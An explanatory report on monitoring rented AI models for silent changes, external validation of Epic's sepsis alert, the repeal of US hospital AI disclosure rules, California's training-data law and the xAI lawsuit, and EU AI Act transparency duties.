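Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of two OpenAI models that are now obsolete. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. The first draft had tested only primes, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that such a test cannot distinguish a model that has become worse at arithmetic from one that now answers "not prime" more often.

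Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The programming itself had not worsened that much, but a bank that passed such answers straight to other software would still have had a breakdown.

A vendor can also change its service by accident. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, Anthropic described faults that had degraded Claude's answers for several weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Anthropic's own tests did not catch the decline that users were reporting. A customer without the vendor's full access to the model may easily miss such a fault too.

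Researchers have since developed better ways to detect a change. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 services that rent out Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services differed measurably. A customer of a closed model has no published weights to use, but can compare this month's answers with last month's. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues warned that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting when a vendor substitutes a lightly compressed model or switches models for only some requests.

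Token probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly asked for a single token (a word or part of one) and averaged the probabilities that the service reported. This detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it requires grey-box access, which not every vendor gives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), also by Chauvin and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't need this access. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, so that a slight change in the model visibly alters how often each one appears. Such prompts were easy to find for models that answer without reasoning first, but many of the models a bank would rent today do reason first.

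These methods tell a bank that the model has changed, but it may have changed for the better. To find out whether a complaint sorter has become less accurate, the bank needs cases with known correct answers, and it needs a lot of them. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The bank wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's power), and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). With a fresh sample in each period, the number of cases per period is

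n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The numerator also reflects how much accuracy varies from sample to sample. The denominator is the square of the fall in accuracy, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. If an employee needs five minutes to decide the right answer for each complaint, checking 1,770 complaints takes almost 150 hours. With 200 cases, the bank could reliably detect only a fall to about 80% or lower. Monthly testing would produce a false alarm about once every 20 months.

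Testing the same cases in both periods takes less labelling. If the new version got 4% of them newly wrong and 1% newly right, about 430 cases would be enough to detect the same fall, and the bank would have to work out the correct answers only once. But old complaints gradually stop resembling new ones, and a vendor that kept them could train on them. A bank could reasonably run a cheap change detector every day, repeat the fixed test whenever the detector raises an alarm, and label a fresh sample a few times a year to check how the model performs for current customers. Hospitals have a similar task with clinical alerts.

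### Responsibility without access

Some of this seems unfair to the bank. The vendor knows how the model works, decides when to change it and could run many of these tests once for all its customers, yet the supervisor holds the bank responsible. Small banks have the least power to negotiate. *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* describes problems that community banks reported to the OCC about their technology suppliers, including restrictive contracts, costly switching, limited access to their own data, and nondisclosure agreements that make it harder to see what they are getting. The OCC has asked for comments on these problems, separately from the request for comments it promised on AI.

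On the other hand, the bank chose the model and earns money from the loans. Only the bank has both the scores and the repayment records, so the vendor could not do all the monitoring. If the bank could answer every question by blaming the vendor, it would have little reason to prefer a vendor that disclosed more. A bank that has to produce evidence about the model will ask the vendor for it before signing the contract.

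This second argument is stronger when every bank has to ask vendors for evidence. A vendor can ignore one small customer that wants test results, but it would lose much of its market if no bank could buy without them. It could also give every bank the same file. SR 11-7 told banks to require this evidence. SR 26-2 still holds banks responsible for bad models but no longer tells them to require anything from vendors, so banks keep most of the burden and lose some of their bargaining power. Large banks can probably insist on good terms anyway. Small banks would do better to pay jointly for one validation of a widely used model, with each bank then checking the results against its own borrowers.

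## The Epic sepsis alert and the federal disclosure rule for hospital AI

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. American hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults a year for it, and each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to detect sepsis early. Every 15 minutes, it uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it sends an alert to a nurse or doctor.

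The first version of Epic's sepsis model calculated a weighted sum of data from the patient's record and converted it into a probability. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hospitals that used it had Epic's recommended range of alert thresholds and the company's own accuracy figure, an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). Nobody outside the company had published a test. Epic has said that its customers' administrators could see the formula and its inputs, so hospitals knew more about the model than courts knew about COMPAS, but they had little evidence that it worked.

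Epic's documentation for its models was similarly uneven. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a review that compared this material with 15 published guidelines for documenting medical models. Most of the models met the dozen most common recommendations, such as stating the tool's purpose and training data, but they met barely 40% of the full 220. The documentation was weakest in showing that the models were fair, reliable and useful.

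### What the first tests found

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published the first large outside test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figure.

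At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert was also of little use where clinicians most needed it.

Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the count of missed cases, because that count depends on the alert threshold. The objection is weak against the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold and which a hospital could have improved only by changing the model's weights.

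The early results also made the model look better than it was, because version 1 included antibiotic orders among its inputs, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. If the doctor orders them at one o'clock, the score crosses the threshold at three, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at five, a simple test counts this as two hours' warning, although the doctor acted two hours before the model. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, discarded the scores that came after clinicians had begun to act. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUROC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of version 1.

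### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had just switched to version 2 of the model. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

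| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC using only scores from before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

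Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the vendor's figure was about right. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and kept most of its performance when the researchers removed any help it might have had from clinicians. They found no sign that it worked unusually badly for patients of any particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. They did not examine whether it saved lives.

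By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan study.

### From a threshold to a day's work

Suppose a hospital has 30,000 patients a year with usable scores and sets its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Suppose also that a nurse spends ten minutes on each patient who sets off an alert. The table shows what would happen in a year if the hospital's patients resembled Michigan's, and if they resembled MetroHealth's. The counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

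| | Like Michigan (threshold 14) | Like MetroHealth (threshold 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 1,230 (4.1%) | 540 (1.8%) |
| Caught | 738 | 324 |
| Missed | 492 | 216 |
| False alarms | 4,891 (17% of the rest) | 1,178 (4% of the rest) |
| Patients with an alert, per day | 15 | 4 |
| Nursing time per year | 938 hours | 250 hours |

The first hospital uses about 76 minutes of nursing time per case caught, and the second uses about 46. Neither is obviously too much for a disease as dangerous as sepsis, if the nurses keep responding to the alerts. Some may stop responding after a few weeks in which seven of every eight alerts were false.

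These counts assume one alert per patient. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stayed above the threshold all day could set off 96 alerts. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The 60% is also too high as a share of all cases, because it leaves out some patients who developed sepsis early. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. Adding them back would give the first hospital about 1,760 cases, of which the alert catches 42%. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

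If the first hospital had copied the second's threshold of 35, it would have had fewer alerts and missed more than 492 cases.

### Why monitoring is harder than testing once

A bank can count defaults because everyone agrees on what a missed payment is, but sepsis has several definitions, and each gives a different list of patients. The 2026 study used Sepsis-3, which requires failing organs and a suspected infection. A computer can't detect suspicion directly, so the researchers inferred it from a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection and nobody treated therefore doesn't count as a case, and if the model also missed that patient, the records show no mistake.

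Treatment also changes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert, 30 of them would develop sepsis without treatment, and prompt antibiotics prevent it in 10. The records will show 20 cases, so the share of correct alerts will seem to have fallen from 30% to 20% because the alert worked. Treatment can also make the alert look more accurate than it is. If a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, but the alert prompts a culture and antibiotics, the patient now meets the definition of sepsis and the alert counts as correct.

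Wong and colleagues say that there is no standard solution to this. They checked for the second problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch, and found no significant change. Running both versions silently, with nobody seeing the alerts, would have been better, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for care. A hospital that has never had a sepsis alert could still run the model silently for a few months and choose a threshold before any nurse's behaviour has changed.

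The model's performance varied across the four sites for reasons that would be hard to predict from a manual. It did best where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a referral centre where more patients develop complicated infections after weeks in bed. A hospital's alert may therefore perform worse after it opens a transplant unit, even if the software stays the same.

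The alert's success rate depends on what is counted and over what period. At Michigan, 13% of patients who triggered an alert later developed sepsis, but only about 2% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. The first figure is more useful to a hospital that puts alerted patients on a watch list, and the second to one that sends a nurse immediately. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

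Many hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, of which 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do, since a hospital that tested one of its ten models once could truthfully say yes. The most common use, at 92% of the hospitals with models, was predicting what would happen to inpatients, which includes alerts like Epic's.

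Small hospitals have a further difficulty, which is arithmetic. To measure the share of cases caught to within five percentage points, when the true figure is about 60%, a hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 369 cases of sepsis

The Michigan-like hospital above sees that many in less than four months. A rural hospital with 2,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would need about nine years, and Epic would surely have replaced the model by then.

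### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, so ONC has influence over companies like Epic. ONC used that influence in its HTI-1 rule, issued in December 2023, to require disclosure about predictive tools from 1 January 2025.

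According to ONC's guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), the rule covers any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Vendors had to give users 31 facts about each such tool they supplied, called source attributes and organized into nine groups.

| Group | Facts | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, source of funding, what the output is and what kind |
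| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whom the training data included, how representative they were, whether they suit the setting, and which demographic, social and health-status data the tool uses |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Methods for making the output fair and for reducing bias |
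| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, where, on whom and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the vendor's data and on outside data, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How anyone monitors accuracy and fairness, and results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the vendor updates the tool and corrects its faults |

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the vendor had to write the facts about its tool in plain language and make them available to users on the screen or through a link. The vendor could mark some facts as unavailable, including outside validation and results on local data. It also had to provide a place for the same facts about other companies' tools, but did not have to fill it in.

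The rule also required vendors to analyse the risks of each tool they supplied, in areas such as validity, reliability, fairness, safety and privacy, take steps to reduce those risks, and set policies for the data they used. They had to keep these practices and the source attributes up to date, and publish a summary of the practices.

HTI-1 dealt with trade secrets mainly by limiting what developers had to disclose. None of the 31 facts called for source code, weights or training records. The facts went to the software's users, and only the summary of risk practices had to be public. Epic's answers would have done little to help a competitor build a rival alert. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had already written a similar document, a short "Model Facts" label for Sepsis Watch, Duke's own sepsis model. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* extended it to fit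 the rule.

### The repeal

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that ends the disclosures after less than two years. According to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule removes the 31 attributes, the risk-management duty and the duty to keep both current. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, notes that three of the rule's instructions take effect later, on 1 January 2027, but ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had put the change to decision-support tools in the earlier group.

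ONC's case for the repeal changed somewhat over time. ONC (2025) noted in its proposal that HTI-1 had cited two executive orders on equity and AI that President Trump had since revoked. It also reported vendors' complaints that they had to support tools using any item in a standard set of health data, even a patient's type of phone number, which few predictions need. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the proposal's other reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's wish to deregulate AI.

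According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC said in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others.

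The complaint about phone numbers is valid, though ONC could have addressed it by shortening the list of data. The claim about clinicians is very likely true, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient has no reason to read about the demographics of a training set, but it proves less than it seems to. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were the committees that buy, approve and oversee a hospital's software. Committee members might open a disclosure twice a year, and counting clicks at the bedside would miss them. A more useful measure would be how many hospitals rejected a tool or changed a threshold because of what they read.

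The other regulators ONC named leave gaps. The FDA does not review many of the decision-support tools inside patient records as medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule concerns unequal treatment, so an alert that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group would not obviously break it.

The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label that shows whether a tool may give biased or wrong results. WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, also opposed the change. TechTarget quotes its more general warning that vendors may keep old functions at first but drop them as their products evolve. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the attributes in machine-readable form, with a version number for each update, so that hospitals and insurers could check them continuously. This would have addressed the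 problem of unread screens better than removing the information from them.

Vendors were happier with the rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, was still studying it but expected several changes to help developers and the hospitals and doctors who use their products.

A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking again at every update. A large university hospital may well get them, but a small hospital that keeps all its patient records with one vendor is in a poor position to insist. A community bank is in a similar position now that SR 26-2 no longer directs banks to demand evidence.

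### What the disclosures could have told hospitals about the sepsis alert

If HTI-1 had applied in 2018, the most useful entry on the first sepsis model's card would probably have been "unavailable" under external validation, where Epic would have had to name an outside test or mark the information as unavailable. A committee that read this next to an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would have known that the figure was Epic's own and that no one had checked it elsewhere. The card would also have shown that the training data came from three health systems and was several years old, which is a reason to doubt that the model would suit a different hospital.

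The model's reliance on antibiotic orders might not have appeared on the card. The rule covered inputs such as race, age, social circumstances and health assessments, but not drug orders. Epic could have listed the reliance under known limitations only if it had recognised it as one. Hospital administrators who could see the formula had a better chance of noticing the antibiotic orders than anyone reading the card, but it took researchers with patient records to show how much those orders mattered.

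No disclosure could have given Michigan the 0.63 figure, because it depended on Michigan's patients. Disclosure also could not have established the right threshold for the hospital, the number of alerts per shift, or whether nurses would act on them before doctors would have acted anyway. Version 2 makes local testing even more important, because each hospital that tunes it ends up with a slightly different model. Wong and colleagues could not determine how the untuned version performs because all four sites had tuned theirs.

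For some faults, a hospital needs both the vendor's disclosure and its own monitoring. Epic's warning about early scores calculated without a blood count is the sort of information that belonged on the card. Epic knows about this limitation but not how quickly each hospital's laboratory works, and the share of sepsis patients affected ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. A hospital that had the warning could calculate its own share from a few months of records. Without the warning, staff might be reassured by a low score in the first hour.

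The repeal could hurt the rural hospital with 40 cases a year the most. It has too few cases to measure its own alert's performance precisely, so it has to rely on tests at similar hospitals. It could have used the attributes to find out whether any such tests existed.

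## California's training-data law and the EU AI Act: publishing versus confidential filing

The federal disclosures about hospital tools went to the hospitals that used them. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data on their own websites, where customers, artists, journalists and rival companies can all read it. xAI has sued to block the requirement. The European Union's AI Act handles the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy by requiring different documents for different readers, with the fullest ones going only to officials.

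### What developers must publish in California

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. Developers must post their documentation before each release and each substantial modification. The law also covers companies that fine-tune someone else's model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). Systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies.

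The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve subjects. The last column below shows which disclosures would cause xAI to lose a trade secret, according to its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

| What the developer must state | Trade secret, according to xAI? |
|---|---|
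| Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Yes |
| Number of data points (ranges and estimates allowed) | Yes |
| Types of data or labels | Yes |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes |
| Whether they contain copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Only if a yes or no is not enough |
| Whether they contain personal information | Only if a yes or no is not enough |
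| Whether they contain aggregate consumer information | Only if a yes or no is not enough |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Only if a yes or no is not enough |
| Whether development used synthetic data | Only if a yes or no is not enough |
| When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | No |
| When the developer first used the datasets | No |

The dispute is therefore mainly about the first five subjects, and about how much detail the state can demand on the rest. The law requires only a "high-level summary". According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier draft required a description of each dataset, but legislators dropped this because a developer's selection of data might itself be proprietary. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law has no exemption for trade secrets.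 The law also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

The first summaries are brief. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and sorts their data into broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary lists similar groups, including public internet data and third-party material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers what an illustrator could learn from such a summary. She might find a source and a collection period to investigate, but she could not find out whether Grok had trained on her drawings, because the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

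### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its own short summary the next day. It then asked the federal court to stop the state from demanding anything fuller while the case continued.

xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that a secret is worthless once published, so forced publication takes all of it. Its example is a developer building a model for legal work. Any rival would think of collecting opinions from court websites, but fewer might think of the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. If the developer had to name those sources, rivals could collect the same material. They could also use the quantity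 of data to see where their own collections fell short, and the cleaning methods to see which data the developer valued.

This is plausible for a list of named sources but much less so for a summary like OpenAI's, because a rival learns nothing from the phrase "public material". Hattingh (2026) similarly argues in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a company with a new way of filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing the method.

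xAI also makes a more conventional version of the claim, that the law interferes so badly with its property as to amount to a taking. Courts decide this by weighing the economic loss, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. xAI says that it began its work in early 2023, almost a year before legislators introduced the bill, and that only competitors have the expertise to use the information. Hattingh replies that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that a firm entering a new industry should expect new rules. The state can also present disclosure as a condition of doing business in California. That argument is weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

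xAI's second claim is that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things, even true things. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that compel speech, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. States rarely meet this test, but commercial speech gets less protection. xAI also argues that the law is meant to influence the opinions in its models' output by exposing the data behind them. Its third claim is that the law is too vague to obey because it does not define "dataset" or specify whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages.

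Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI an injunction against California's training-data law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not said that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Companies can often show a judge their secrets under seal, so xAI might have been able to prove that it had trade secrets without making them public.

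Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between competing products. The state therefore had to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he thought the evidence was too thin to say whether the law went further than necessary, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its speech claim. He found the vagueness claim weaker, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

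### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its argument that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech. California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also said that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish.

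That defence makes AB 2013 easier to uphold but less useful. Disclosing only a few broad categories would do xAI very little harm, but it would also tell readers very little. Readers might learn something if the state can require named sources, but so would xAI's competitors.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. Almost any fact about a product might help somebody compare it with another. The requirement that a law go no further than necessary sets a limit in principle, but no court has yet decided how much detail about training data it allows. The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish.

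The ruling could affect more than training data. Courts apply a lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, to some purely factual disclosures. xAI wants to limit this test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that this would call into question other AI transparency laws in California and New York, and perhaps financial and environmental disclosures. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that instead urges a relaxed test for any law that gives people accurate information about commercial products.

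The judges could uphold some parts of the law and block others. In a dispute over California's climate rules, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court could similarly distinguish between requiring a developer to disclose when it collected its data and requiring it to name every supplier.

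### Redaction under SB 53

California took more care over trade secrets in SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026 and addresses catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new one. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risks.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

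Suppose a company's framework says it restricts access to a model that scores above a certain level on a test of bioweapons knowledge, but the company redacts the level. The company explains in a note that the figure would reveal how the test works. Readers cannot judge whether the limit is low enough. They also cannot tell whether the explanation is honest, since no official has to approve the redaction. Under the EU court's ruling on credit scores, a company that claims information is secret must show it to an authority or a court. Under SB 53, the company must keep an unredacted copy, which would help the attorney general in an investigation but might never leave the company's files.

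SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public has no right to see these summaries. Hattingh expects laws of this kind to survive legal challenges more easily than AB 2013, partly because they exempt trade secrets and because preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than helping people choose a chatbot.

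### Who sees what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires different information about these models for different audiences, and Article 92 provides for access to the model itself.

| Who receives it | What the developer provides | Where in the Act |
|---|---|---|
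| The public | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | Article 53(1)(d) |
| Companies that build on the model | Its capabilities and limits, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design choices and the reasons for them, how the developer obtained and selected data, checks for bias, test results, computing and energy use | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
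| The European Commission, when it evaluates a model | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Article 92 |

The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. It gives the amount of data in very broad ranges, but for web pages it must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected. Small companies can list fewer. This list is far more informative than "public material", although an illustrator with a small website would probably still not find her site on it. The requirement also weakens the claim that naming sources in California would destroy a secret, at least for large websites and for models released in both California and the EU. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

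Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model gets more information than the public does. The model's developer must tell the company enough to understand what the model can and cannot do, but can protect its trade secrets. Developers of most open-source models do not have to prepare documents for regulators or for companies that build on their models, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data.

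The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documentation and further information (Article 91). If that is not enough to show whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model and appoint independent experts to help (Article 92). It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Article 78 requires officials and the experts they use to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it.

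### Monitoring high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk systems concern how well a system works in use, which neither AB 2013 nor the training-data summary addresses. These rules were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

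The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use (Article 72). It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (Article 73). The deployer must monitor the system too, tell the provider about risks, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months (Article 26). The Act treats a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance as having met the monitoring duty, so how well a bank monitors its systems will depend largely on how demanding its supervisors are.

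Article 13 requires some of the same information as the American source attributes. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Most providers of systems in the December 2027 group must also put the instructions in a public database, though not for police or migration systems. An applicant could then look up the accuracy that the company claims for the tool that rejected her. The provider keeps the results of later monitoring to itself unless an authority asks for them.

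Authorities that supervise high-risk systems can see the training and test data. They can demand source code only if testing and other checks have not been enough and they need the code to assess whether the system complies (Article 74). Leaving source code until last is sensible, since patient records revealed the model's faults in the sepsis case, and the judge in the nH Predict case found the code less relevant than the insurer's instructions to its staff.

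### Whether published summaries help anyone

Researchers and consumer groups have suggested many uses for the summaries. Users might check the collection dates to see whether a model's knowledge is out of date, or avoid a model trained on personal information. Hattingh adds that knowing the sources could help specialists estimate the risk that someone has planted harmful material in the data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers say that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", where a model's training data included the questions used to test it.

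A customer needs detailed information about training data to tell whether a model's test score is inflated by contamination, meaning that the model was trained on some of the test questions. Suppose a vendor reports that its model answered 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. If 400 of the questions were in the training data, the model might have got 380 of those right and only 420 of the other 600. A customer with new questions should then expect about 70%. If the vendor discloses only that the model trained on "publicly available internet data", the customer has reason to suspect contamination but can't tell whether the data included the test. The customer could find out more by testing the model on newly written questions.

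In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) considers the early summaries too vague to hold anyone to account. Copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether their work is included, and no one can use it to compare how the data might affect different groups of people. Orr partly blames copyright lawsuits, since a developer that names its sources may help future plaintiffs.

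Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem, because they would leave out the decisions that produced the datasets. AI companies run their own web crawlers, programs that follow links and save pages. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. Two companies could therefore truthfully report "public web pages" and have quite different collections. Even a full list of pages would not explain why others were missing, so people whose language or community is poorly represented would not know which decision to challenge.

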